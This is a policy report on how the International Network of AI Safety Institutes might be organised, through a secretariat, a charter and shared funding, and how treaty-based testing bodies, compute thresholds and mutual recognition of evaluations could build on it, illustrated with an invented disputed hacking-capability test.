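The network's ten members have no procedure for adopting a rule that one of them opposes, and no permanent staff to follow up on the rules they adopt. Several research organisations have proposed ways to provide both, mostly in the weeks before the San Francisco meeting in November 2024, when governments had not yet decided how the network would run.

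Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) set out the most detailed design in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They described the network as a gathering of entities rather than an entity itself, and argued that a firmer structure would make members feel more responsible for improving the network.

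### Core, associate and observer members

The IAPS design has three tiers of membership. Core members would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, would join working groups and sit in on decisions without voting. Observers could include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies, and would contribute to particular projects.

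More members would bring money, staff and legitimacy, but some would have weak security or little expertise, and existing members see others, most obviously China, as rivals. Core members could admit China's government as an associate, or keep it out and invite particular Chinese institutions as observers, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used testing platform. Adan and colleagues would let AI companies be observers at most, keep them out of discussions about the network's priorities, and perhaps first require them to comply with the safety commitments they had made at the White House and in Seoul.

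The tiers would have caused trouble among the founders. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, noted that Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute. On a strict reading of the IAPS criteria, these two of the ten founders might have lost their votes at the first meeting. CSIS proposed that only new applicants should have to show enough expertise and capacity to contribute. That would demote no existing member, but it would give members with very different abilities equal standing.

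Adan and colleagues also proposed small working groups, some permanent and some set up for a single project, so that interested members could go ahead without waiting for the least willing one. This wouldn't depend on votes. The network already works this way to a small extent, as three institutes ran the cybersecurity tests in its third joint exercise. Formal groups would add a leader, a deadline and a duty to report back. They would help with producing a test, but not with setting a rule that has to cover every member, such as a deadline for sharing dangerous findings.

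### Who would run the secretariat

In 2024 the UK and US institutes, with help from the US State Department, were already organising the network's meetings and passing information between members. Adan and colleagues wanted to make this arrangement official. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would hold permanent positions in a small secretariat, and one to three other core members would join them in turn. Its members would represent their governments, which makes it closer to a steering group than to an independent staff. Adan and colleagues chose this design because they did not want the secretariat to become a separate centre of power so early.

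The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, set out a wider choice in *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. It compares three models:

- A rotating secretariat would pass from one member country to the next, as the G7 presidency does. Members would share the work and no country could dominate for long, but priorities would shift and knowledge would get lost at each handover.
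- A secretariat fixed in one country, as the World Bank's is, would give the network stable leadership and let it use the host's existing staff and contacts. Other members might see it as biased towards the host.
- A secretariat inside an intergovernmental organisation such as the UN or the OECD would bring credibility, legal immunity and a structured way to collect money. It would also bring slow procedures and might pull attention away from frontier risks, quite apart from the question of duplicating the host's own work on AI.

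Rotation suits a secretariat that mainly holds meetings much better than one that keeps test records, because each new host would have to take over the files, the software and the relationships with the people who understand them. With ten members and one-year terms, a country would also wait nine years between turns, long enough to lose most of the staff who had done the job before.

*Safer together* proposes that the secretariat's duties include aligning research plans, standardising evaluations, managing admissions, drafting terms of reference, raising money and representing the network abroad. CSIS focused on leadership, and thought members that contributed more money, time and expertise should eventually have more say. It expected this to favour the UK and the US, and urged the US to earn the lead through its funding. The Centre for Future Generations left the network's design to later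 research, but predicted in 2024 that the UK would remain the leading member because of its early start, funding and success in hiring.

The AI summits have a problem similar to the network's. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared a light arrangement run by each host, a fully independent secretariat and a hybrid of the two. It recommended the hybrid, in which a small core team stays on from one summit to the next while each host adds its own people and keeps much of its control over the agenda. The team could grow later if members found they needed more.

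They also pointed out that governments usually start an international body by signing a treaty or agreement. This creates an organisation, whose secretariat then calls the meetings. The UN climate conferences work like this. The AI summits began with the meetings, as the network more or less did too. Starting this way is cheap and flexible, but it can make later negotiations harder, because participants must agree on rules that may take away some of their existing habits and privileges.

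Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the summits still relied on an ad hoc secretariat, and they again argued for a more durable one. Governments had had a workable design throughout that time. The 2025 memo had identified sustained political will as the main difficulty, a greater one than choosing between structures.

The table compares the three designs for the network with the UK's present role as Network Coordinator.

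| | Adan and colleagues | *Safer together* | CSIS | UK as Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Organise meetings, pass on information, deal with other bodies | The same, plus admissions, fundraising and research planning | Agree a research agenda and meet about every six months | Organise the work and lead the drafting of guidance |
| Host | UK and US permanently, others in turn | A rotating country, a fixed country or an intergovernmental body | Leadership earned by contribution | UK |
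| Funding | Voluntary at first, later perhaps a formula based on GDP | GDP-based shares possible under an intergovernmental host | Larger contributors gain influence | No common budget |
| Voting | Core members only | Left open | Consensus at first, later more say for larger contributors | Consensus |
| Membership | Three tiers | Clear criteria, with regional bodies able to represent several countries | Open to countries that can show they would contribute | The ten founders |
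| Confidential results | Some sharing, but no access to unreleased models through the network | Agreed protocols for sharing data and for emergencies | Warns of legal limits on sharing | Each member decides |

### Handling confidential results

Sharing test results is one of the main reasons to have a network, but it is also where a secretariat could do the most damage. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for these two institutes, which have the best access to models, to decide what to share. They would first ask whether sharing an item would help the network, then whether the item is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or endanger national security.

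Information that easily passes these tests, such as testing software, evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident, would go to every member by default. Thurnherr would have the institutes decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods, forecasts of future models' capabilities, and results for models already on the market. They would withhold results for unreleased models, as well as access to those models and their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), although they might share some of this with a trusted ally.

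Adan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about unreleased models. A developer that gives the UK institute early access might stop if nine other governments could see the results, particularly as one of the ten members is a regulator. The network has no power to make the developer continue.

These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the case for a secretariat as a safety measure. A warning is most useful before a model's release, which is when Thurnherr would keep it from the network. In the earlier example, where a test finds three days before launch that a model can help with a biological weapon, a network with a ten-person secretariat would learn of the danger no sooner than it does now. Members could reduce the problem by agreeing to send one another alerts that give the type and urgency of the danger but no details of the model or the method. Canada's later proposal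 to send jailbreaking methods securely to members goes further than Thurnherr's scheme.

Adan and colleagues suggested learning from how financial intelligence units, which are national agencies that receive reports of suspicious transactions, exchange information. Many do this through the Egmont Group, which has a charter and a secretariat but no treaty. Under the group's principles, an agency needs the sender's consent before it passes information on or uses it for a new purpose. If the network copied this rule, Singapore could tell the EU AI Office about a fault in a model without worrying that the office would use the information in a case against the developer. But the office might have to find the fault again itself before it could act.

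### What a charter would add

A charter would turn at least some of the mission statement's plans into duties. Suppose one clause required any member that found a severe danger in a released model to alert the others within seven days or explain in writing why it had not. An institute that did neither would be breaking a rule, and the others could ask for an explanation or suspend its right to vote.

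A charter would also settle practical matters that the mission statement leaves open:

- who may join, and how a member can lose its place
- which decisions need everyone's agreement and which need only a majority
- who appoints the coordinator, and for how long
- how members share the costs
- what a member may do with information it receives from another.

CSIS made a more modest proposal in 2024, asking for a clear statement of the network's goals, research plans and ways of working. *Safer together* called for terms of reference and membership criteria. Either would have provided part of what a charter would contain, but a statement of goals doesn't specify what happens when members disagree.

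A charter differs from a treaty mainly in its legal force. States that join a treaty accept obligations under international law, often after a vote in parliament, and can use the treaty to give an organization binding powers. Ministers or heads of agencies can adopt a charter themselves and revise it at a later meeting. The Financial Stability Board, through which the large economies coordinate financial regulation, has had a charter since 2009. It sets out membership, commitments and the role of a secretariat, but expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. In 2013 the board became an association under Swiss law, which gave it legal personality without a treaty.

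Because the charter would have no legal force, a duty in it to share results would not override any promise the UK institute had made to a developer to keep them secret. Members would first need to write an exception for this sharing into their agreements with developers, and some developers might refuse to sign.

Majority voting would have similar limits. In the earlier example, where eight members accept a one-week deadline for warnings and two don't, it would let the eight adopt the deadline. The network would lose little if the two were Kenya and Singapore, but if one were the US, the deadline might still miss most of the findings that matter, because the US centre tests many of the leading American models and could ignore the vote or leave.

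### What ten staff would cost

The institutes' own budgets give a rough estimate of what a secretariat would cost. According to CSIS, most institutes had around $10 million a year in 2024, and the more established ones employed about 20 to 30 people, or $330,000 to $500,000 per person. At that rate, a secretariat with ten staff would cost $3.3 million to $5 million a year. The cost could well be lower, since institutes also pay for research and computing power that a secretariat wouldn't need, though travel, translation and secure communications would add to it.

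If a secretariat cost $4 million and the ten members split it equally, each would pay $400,000. That would be 4% of the budget of an institute with $10 million, but 0.6% of the UK institute's budget, which CSIS put at about $65 million.

Members could instead pay in proportion to what they spend on their institutes. If the UK spends $65 million and each of the other nine spends $10 million, the total is $155 million. The UK would then pay 42% of the cost, or about $1.68 million, and each of the others about $258,000. The $10 million figure is a crude assumption, since Canada's C$50 million over five years is roughly US$7 million a year, and Kenya would presumably pay much less than the average.

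The GDP-based formula that Adan and colleagues mention would make the US pay the most instead of the UK. Because France and the EU are both members, it would also count the French economy twice unless the other members agreed to subtract it.

None of these sums is large for a government. The $11 million that governments and foundations pledged at the launch for research on synthetic content would have paid for ten staff for almost three years. Even so, regular payments may be hard to secure. The Centre for Future Generations noted that Congress funded the US institute one year at a time, whereas the UK had promised to maintain its institute's funding until 2030.

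The choice of formula matters more if votes are proportional to contributions, as CSIS's principle could imply. If contributions were based on institute budgets, the UK and any two other members would hold 55% of the votes and could outvote the remaining seven. Seven governments seem unlikely to agree to that. It would be safer to let large contributors lead particular projects while each member keeps one vote on common rules.

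### How far the UK's appointment goes

The UK became Network Coordinator in December 2025, and Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that its institute would do the work. This arrangement came closest to the model of a secretariat fixed in one country. The change was smaller than the title of Coordinator suggests, because the UK institute had been supporting the network's projects informally since 2024, but it made one body clearly responsible for work that the UK and the US had shared.

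The UK has handled the ordinary tasks of a secretariat fairly well. The meetings in San Diego and Seoul were seven months apart, with another planned for Delhi in between, so the network has roughly kept to the six-monthly schedule that CSIS recommended. Members also finished their first guidance document, and in Seoul they showed one another their testing tools, including a new engineering manual from UK AISI. Some of this would probably have happened without a coordinator, but someone had to collect the drafts and get ten institutes to approve them.

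The appointment did much less to clarify the network's rules. The UK's published accounts of the role don't fill any of the gaps in the mission statement or explain how members would choose the next coordinator. A permanent secretariat could plan a three-year testing programme, but a coordinator with no announced term beyond 2026 has less reason to start one.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is harsher, calling the network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal" because the US had withdrawn from joint testing. The US was not listed as a participant in the third joint exercise. But that exercise took place before the UK became coordinator, and the US centre later hosted the San Diego meeting and supplied the draft on which the network's guidance builds. The criticism is fairer of the network's joint testing than of its work on shared methods.

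The Paris Declaration of November 2026 could create more work than a coordinator can manage. In the text that Government.nl published, the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and the results of stress tests. Someone would have to check each entry, remove dangerous details and correct mistakes, year after year. The signatories recognise that the network can help make results comparable, but they don't assign anyone to run the repository. They also commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and see value in strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents. They leave open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover.

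Such a repository would be a good first project for a small permanent staff. But the network could not simply take it over, because only four of its ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) have governments that signed the declaration. The repository would also need a standard reporting format, which participants in San Diego could not agree on.

### Host influence, bureaucracy and hostile governments

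Whoever runs a secretariat writes the first drafts, proposes the agenda and keeps the records, so the host can shape decisions without winning a vote. Rotating positions would reduce this influence, as would the G20's practice of having the past, present and next hosts work together. The network's experience is mildly reassuring. The UK was coordinating the network when it published its first guidance, but that guidance built on American advice, so coordination hasn't given the UK control over the content.

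A secretariat may be at greater risk from depending on its host than from being dominated by it. When the US institute became the network's first chair, SIIA, a software industry trade association, was warning that the institute's future was unclear. A secretariat inside a single institute could lose its staff or its purpose whenever the host government changed its mind. This is a good reason to spread the staff across several members or make the secretariat a separate legal entity.

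The worry about bureaucracy also has some force. Velasco and colleagues warned in 2025 that moving too quickly to a formal secretariat could use up resources and make cooperation less flexible. A secretariat of ten would equal between a third and half of the staff of a typical established institute in 2024. If members lent their own specialists, the smaller institutes would lose people they could hardly spare. Starting with two or three organisers would be more sensible, and would cost roughly $1 million a year on the same estimate. Adan and colleagues observed that secretariats elsewhere had started small and grown over time. They offered this as a reason not to worry about a modest beginning, but the same growth could concern anyone who dislikes bureaucracy.

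A secretariat would also give hostile governments a target. Foreign intelligence services would be interested in any central store of test results, so the secretariat should hold only an index and leave sensitive files with the institutes that produced them. A member government that turned against the project could stop paying. If members paid equal shares, one departure would raise each remaining member's bill from $400,000 to $444,000. If shares were based on institute budgets, losing the UK would raise the average bill for the other nine from $258,000 to $444,000, an increase of 72%. Equal shares would cost poorer members more but make the network less dependent on any one member, and the others could agree to cover Kenya's share.

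A network with no budget and no charter gives a hostile government little to oppose, as defenders of the present arrangement say. But a hostile member can already block a text by withholding consent, and outsiders may never learn which member did so. A recorded vote would at least make the refusal public.

A charter that ended the veto would be hard to adopt because, under present practice, all ten members would have to agree to it, including any government that benefits from its veto. Some members could adopt a charter first and invite the others to join later. But if the US stayed out, the new body would begin without the government best placed to test most of the leading American models.

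## Proposals for a treaty-based testing body built from national institutes

A charter cannot oblige a government to stop a dangerous model, and a government that dislikes the charter can stay out. Some researchers therefore want a treaty that would make countries test frontier models and act on the results. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed such proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found three main reasons for acting internationally. AI hardware comes through a global supply chain, so no country can check compliance alone. A model's harm can cross borders. Competition between countries could lead all of them to neglect safety.

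A treaty could build its testing body from the national institutes, which already have evaluators and working relationships with developers, instead of creating a new agency. In late 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Scholefield and colleagues take these tests as evidence that public bodies in different countries can audit frontier models and share what they learn. But the developers had agreed to the tests, so the tests don't show what would happen if a developer or its government objected.

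### The 2023 survey

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published before any of the institutes existed, described four possible bodies: a commission to build scientific agreement about AI, an organisation to set and monitor safety standards, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research.

The standards organisation comes closest to a treaty-based testing body. At its least intrusive, it would collect countries' own reports on their compliance, as the Paris climate agreement does. It could go further and check how well each country regulates its companies, which is how the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) works. Or it could inspect large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder as the monitoring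 became more intrusive. To encourage other countries to join, members could refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, as states close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification.

The survey mentioned a proposed British taskforce, which later became the UK institute, as a possible base for multilateral research, but it gave national institutes no role. The ICAO approach would suit them best, because national bodies would do the testing and the international body would check that they did it properly. Robert Trager and colleagues developed this idea the same year. Their proposed organisation would certify whole countries rather than companies, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

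### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues would give the institutes much more power. Their treaty would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Earlier proposals for international agreements put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes choose the figure and revise it.

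Models above the threshold would face audits during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Institutes or other public bodies would run the most sensitive evaluations, with access to some or all of a model's inner workings. Accredited private firms could check whether the developer protects its models from theft and manages risk properly. An institute could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below an agreed level.

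The treaty is "conditional" because member states must make sure that a model's development pauses if the institutes audit it and decide that it poses an unacceptable risk. This would give a research body like the UK institute far more authority than it has now.

The proposal does not define an unacceptable risk or provide a way to settle disagreements between institutes. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who warns against reading too much into a high score. A model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests first identifying evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts, and then designing tests based on it.

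### An atomic energy agency for AI

Belfield (2024) gives the network a place in a longer plan. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would develop in five phases:

1. The institutes evaluate a new generation of frontier models.
2. The network builds ways to share data and test together.
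3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on common safeguards.
4. Monitors check whether companies and countries keep to them.
5. Inspectors carry out trial audits of data centres.

The first phase has happened, as has part of the second. According to Belfield, institutes create a standard when they agree on the best way to run a test and their governments then write that method into national rules. The new agency would later check that countries follow these standards.

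Belfield's plan uses access to chips as the incentive for joining. It includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. Stockpiling would not help a country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

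Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies and exclude China, partly because of fears of espionage, whereas Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty must include both the US and China to work. A group of allies would be easier to form, but it would have no right to test Chinese models. It might also face a rival. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

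### The treaty drafts of 2026

The most detailed recent draft agreement hardly relies on the institutes' tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets it out, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented it at a 2026 conference. They want to halt, possibly for decades, progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

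Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The US and China would be the first members of the council in charge of the agreement. Scher and colleagues prefer limits on training because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, and controls become much harder once a dangerous model exists.

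National institutes could still provide staff for a treaty body. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a technical body that would coordinate checks on restricted research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests staffing such a body with representatives of the countries that sign the treaty. But whether a training run could go ahead would depend on its size rather than on an institute's evaluation of the model.

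A related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does provide for evaluations. Under its *Article XIII*, officials of a new international agency would run them at the agency's own sites or at monitored computing centres. Governments might receive a summary of the results but could not access other countries' models without the owner's permission. Having the agency run the evaluations would prevent an institute from being lenient with its own country's developers, but the agency would compete with the institutes for evaluators.

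Other proposals start with broader commitments. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, calls for flexible commitments backed by independent testing. Technical bodies would keep the rules up to date, and political bodies would impose consequences on those who ignored the rules. The institutes could do the technical bodies' job. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the United Nations to consider a framework convention (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Such a treaty first sets principles and creates institutions, and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols.

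A binding treaty can still be weak if its exemptions are broad. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, exempts most private-sector activity and national security uses. Hoxtell (2025) concludes in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that these exemptions will probably limit its effect. A testing treaty with the same exemptions would not cover most frontier models.

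### From the network to a treaty body

Taken together, the proposals suggest a route of six steps, and much of it doesn't need a treaty.

| Step | What national institutes would do | Is a treaty needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Common methods | Agree how to run and score tests | No, the network already works on this |
| Accreditation | Pass a review of their staff, methods and security | No, institutes can review one another |
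| Mutual recognition | Accept one another's results as if they were their own | Not for advice to ministers, but a result with legal force abroad needs national law or a binding agreement |
| Guaranteed access | Test models by right | National law is enough for the home institute, but a treaty could secure the same right for foreign ones |
| Capability thresholds | Propose the levels and revise them | Not for a political agreement, but yes for levels that bind governments |
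| Duty to act | Report that a model has crossed a threshold | Yes, if governments owe the duty to one another |

National measurement laboratories, which maintain their countries' standards for units such as the metre and the kilogram, have already taken the second and third steps in their own field. In 1999 their directors, including NIST's, signed an arrangement to recognise one another's calibration certificates. The arrangement operates under a treaty of 1875 but is not itself a treaty. A laboratory earns recognition by measuring the same things as its peers in joint comparisons and by showing that it has a sound quality system.

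The network's joint testing exercises could be used to compare institutes' results. An institute might qualify if its score for a reference model were within two points of its peers' scores. Under that rule, the UK and US teams would have had to explain their nine-point gap on the 2024 reading test before qualifying.

Mutual recognition matters because countries will guard their most sensitive models. Scholefield and colleagues point out that an institute may be able to run tests that need deep access and security clearance only on its own country's models. Other countries would then have to rely on that institute's results, even though it might have reasons to protect a national champion. Institutes should therefore be accredited before their results are recognized, and accreditation should include spot checks by outsiders.

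A country can accept another country's test results without accepting its decisions. Under a 1981 OECD decision, member countries must accept one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods, but each country decides whether to allow the chemical. AI institutes could accept one another's test results on similar terms, which would save developers from repeating tests and leave decisions about release to each government.

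Thresholds will be harder to agree on. Governments said in Seoul in 2024 that they planned to develop proposals for them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends common risk categories and cites the IAEA's scale for nuclear events, which runs from minor anomalies to major accidents. But that scale ranks events after they happen, and an AI threshold would have to take effect before any harm occurred.

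The final step has the clearest need for a treaty. A country can pass a law requiring its own regulator to act, but it can repeal that law at any time, and other countries have no legal claim if it does. According to Komaitis's summary, the institution suggested in the Finnish and Norwegian call for controls would convene states when a model crossed a threshold. This would oblige states to meet, which is easier for them to accept than an obligation to stop a release.

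### A disputed test

Suppose a treaty has two rules. Developers must give notice of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a government must block the release of any model that can complete at least half of a class of difficult hacking tasks. (The rules, the countries and the results here are invented.)

A company in country A plans to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about three times the threshold, so the company notifies A's institute. The firm that rents out the chips confirms the notice before giving the company access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes this check in *Verification of Frontier AI*.

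After the model is trained, the institutes of countries A and B each test it on 60 tasks. The model completes 24 tasks (40%) in A's test and 36 (60%) in B's. With so few tasks, each result has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true rate could be from 28% to 52% on A's figures and from 48% to 72% on B's. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about once in 40 times, so the institutes probably tested in different ways.

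Both ranges include 50%, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If governments must show that the model is dangerous, even B's result doesn't justify blocking it, because the true rate could be 48%. Even A's result allows a true rate of 52%, so it doesn't clear the model if the developer must show that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues review writers who differ on this. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers provide evidence of safety, while Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger. If the treaty didn't settle the question, the two governments would probably argue about it when they had to decide whether to block a model.

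The institutes exchange transcripts and find that B gave the model 50 million tokens for each attempt and A gave it 5 million. The treaty requires tests of best-case performance, so B's budget was correct. An institute in country C then runs 240 new tasks with that budget, and the model completes 138 of them, or 57.5%. The margin of error is now about 6 points, which puts the true rate between 51% and 64%. The model is over the threshold whichever side has the burden of proof.

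A panel of institutes from other countries confirms the finding, so A's government must block the release. The company then adds safeguards that make the model refuse hacking requests. Whether it can release the new version depends on whether the treaty applies to the model's underlying abilities or to the product that the public can use. If it applies to the product, and C's testers get the protected version to complete only 6 of the 240 tasks, the company can release it. But someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards, so A's government might also require better security.

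Country A's government could still refuse to act. The other members could then ban the product from their markets or, under Belfield's plan, stop selling advanced chips to A. The threat to withhold chips would work on a country that imports them, but much less well on the US, whose companies design most of them.

### Counting material and inferring danger

Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than the institutes in this example. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg. If the inspectors measure 104 kg, they can compare the missing kilogram with their measurement error and with 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb.

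An AI model's capabilities can't be balanced like that, because scores depend on the test settings, and a model that fails a test today may pass it next month with better software around it. An inventory also might not reveal a theft, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

Belfield responds by proposing to monitor training, which needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. The chip industry is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear goods that supplier countries control, while only one to three companies handle many steps in making advanced AI chips. Inspectors could in principle verify the 100,000 chips in the example.

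Compute, however, is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continues, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in three years' time will be as capable as one trained today with 27 times as much. A fixed compute limit would allow more capable models each year. A treaty could sensibly use compute to choose which models to test, but it would still need evaluations to decide what to do about them.

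Nuclear and AI inspection would still have some things in common. Before 1991 the IAEA checked the material that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Many countries have since given it wider powers to look for undeclared activity, which it does by combining satellite images, environmental samples and trade records. Inspectors looking for hidden data centres would work in a similar way. But a trace of highly enriched uranium in the wrong place is much clearer evidence than a high score on a hacking test.

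Critics of the comparison also argue that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about the danger from AI. Belfield answers that evaluations will produce evidence about it. This is reasonable, although governments could read the same evidence differently, as the disputed test shows. Critics also argue that the IAEA has failed, and Belfield answers that most assessments judge it a success.

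The IAEA's division of labour may be more useful to the institutes than its measuring techniques. Under its standard agreements, each country keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and the agency's inspectors verify them independently. National institutes could test their own countries' models, while a small international team repeated some of the tests. This would require fewer international staff than *Article XIII* proposes, and would be more trustworthy than letting each institute make the final judgement on its own country's developers.

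### Secrecy, speed and sovereignty

Developers and governments would worry about foreign inspectors stealing secrets. Belfield recalls that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. Belfield proposes limiting what inspectors see, for instance by letting them check only a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

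The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a method called confidential computing, which could protect the model during the test. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the tasks, and both run software that each has reviewed. Each side learns only the final result. The board acknowledges that the method might not withstand every attack by a state. It would also stop evaluators from reading the transcripts to find out why two scores differed.

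Rival governments could instead build and guard a neutral data centre together, or put monitoring devices into the chips. Of the experts the board consulted about the devices, the most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that several treaty proposals, including Belfield's, depend on technical tools that are not yet good enough. So secrecy is a stronger objection to monitoring between rivals than to shared testing among allies, who can start with ordinary audits.

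Treaties are also slow. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s. If the treaty in the example took two years to come into force and efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a model trained with just less compute than the treaty's threshold could by then be as capable as one that needed nine times as much when negotiators chose the threshold.

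Treaties usually keep their rules from becoming outdated by letting members change numerical limits without ratifying the treaty again, as the Montreal Protocol does. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the NPT left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. For AI, Miotti and Wasil suggest reviewing the compute threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. Even with this flexibility, governments would need time to sign the treaty and pass laws to carry it out, which is a good reason to begin with the steps that don't need a treaty.

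Sovereignty is the hardest problem because the treaty matters most when a powerful government wants to ignore it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Scher and colleagues accept that the US and China aren't yet worried enough to agree to a halt. A testing treaty would require less of them, but it could still delay a model that their armed forces wanted.

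Supporters can make such a treaty easier to accept through the terms they propose. Scholefield and colleagues leave the power to pause development with national governments, so no international official could shut down a company. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest frontier data centre project so far took about four months to build, so a member would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

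An exit clause makes joining less risky, but country A could use it to avoid the result of the disputed test. It could give notice when C's institute began work and release the model four months later. The treaty could prevent this by keeping its rules in force for any model a developer had reported before the withdrawal, though some governments might then refuse to sign.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that even partly successful agreements can make the world more stable and reduce suffering, and notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention has had violators too. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. If the main danger is criminals misusing widely available models, testing most of those models removes many opportunities for harm. But if one uncontrollable system could cause a global catastrophe, a treaty that covered every developer but one could still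 fail.

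## What the network has produced since 2024

Several of the treaty proposals assume that national institutes can test models together, and the network's record is the best evidence of how well they do it. In two years, the ten member governments have produced more than communiqués. They have run three joint tests, translated thousands of test questions and written a detailed guide to automated evaluation. There is much less evidence that anyone outside the network has used this work, or that any model is safer because of it.

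### The launch documents

The network issued two communiqués at its November 2024 launch: a mission statement and a joint statement that risk assessments should have six qualities, such as being transparent and reproducible. According to NIST, members planned to ask the experts in San Francisco how to put these qualities into practice and to build a roadmap from the answers. It isn't clear that they ever finished the roadmap.

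The network's *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* has more substance. It covers safeguards against harmful images, ways to show where content came from, the effect of faked content on public trust, and better detection. It is specific enough to help a researcher choose a project. For example, it notes that watermarks hidden in machine-written text don't survive translation. The agenda is not binding, and the published version lists every founding member except the US as a supporter.

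Donors responded to the agenda by pledging more than $11 million. That total counts only one year of Korea's four-year commitment, so the full sum was closer to $17 million. The largest first-year pledge was $3.8 million from USAID, the US aid agency, but it was for responsible AI in partner countries generally, and only part of it was for research on synthetic content. The US government closed USAID in 2025. It is not established how much of the pledged money donors spent or what research it paid for.

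### From school mathematics to ten languages

The joint testing exercises are the network's most distinctive output. Members ran all three between November 2024 and July 2025.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two in each of two strands, all unnamed |
| Tests | School mathematics, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking challenges |
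| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with repeat tests by Australia and Japan | Singapore, UK, EU AI Office and Australia, with variations by France and Korea |

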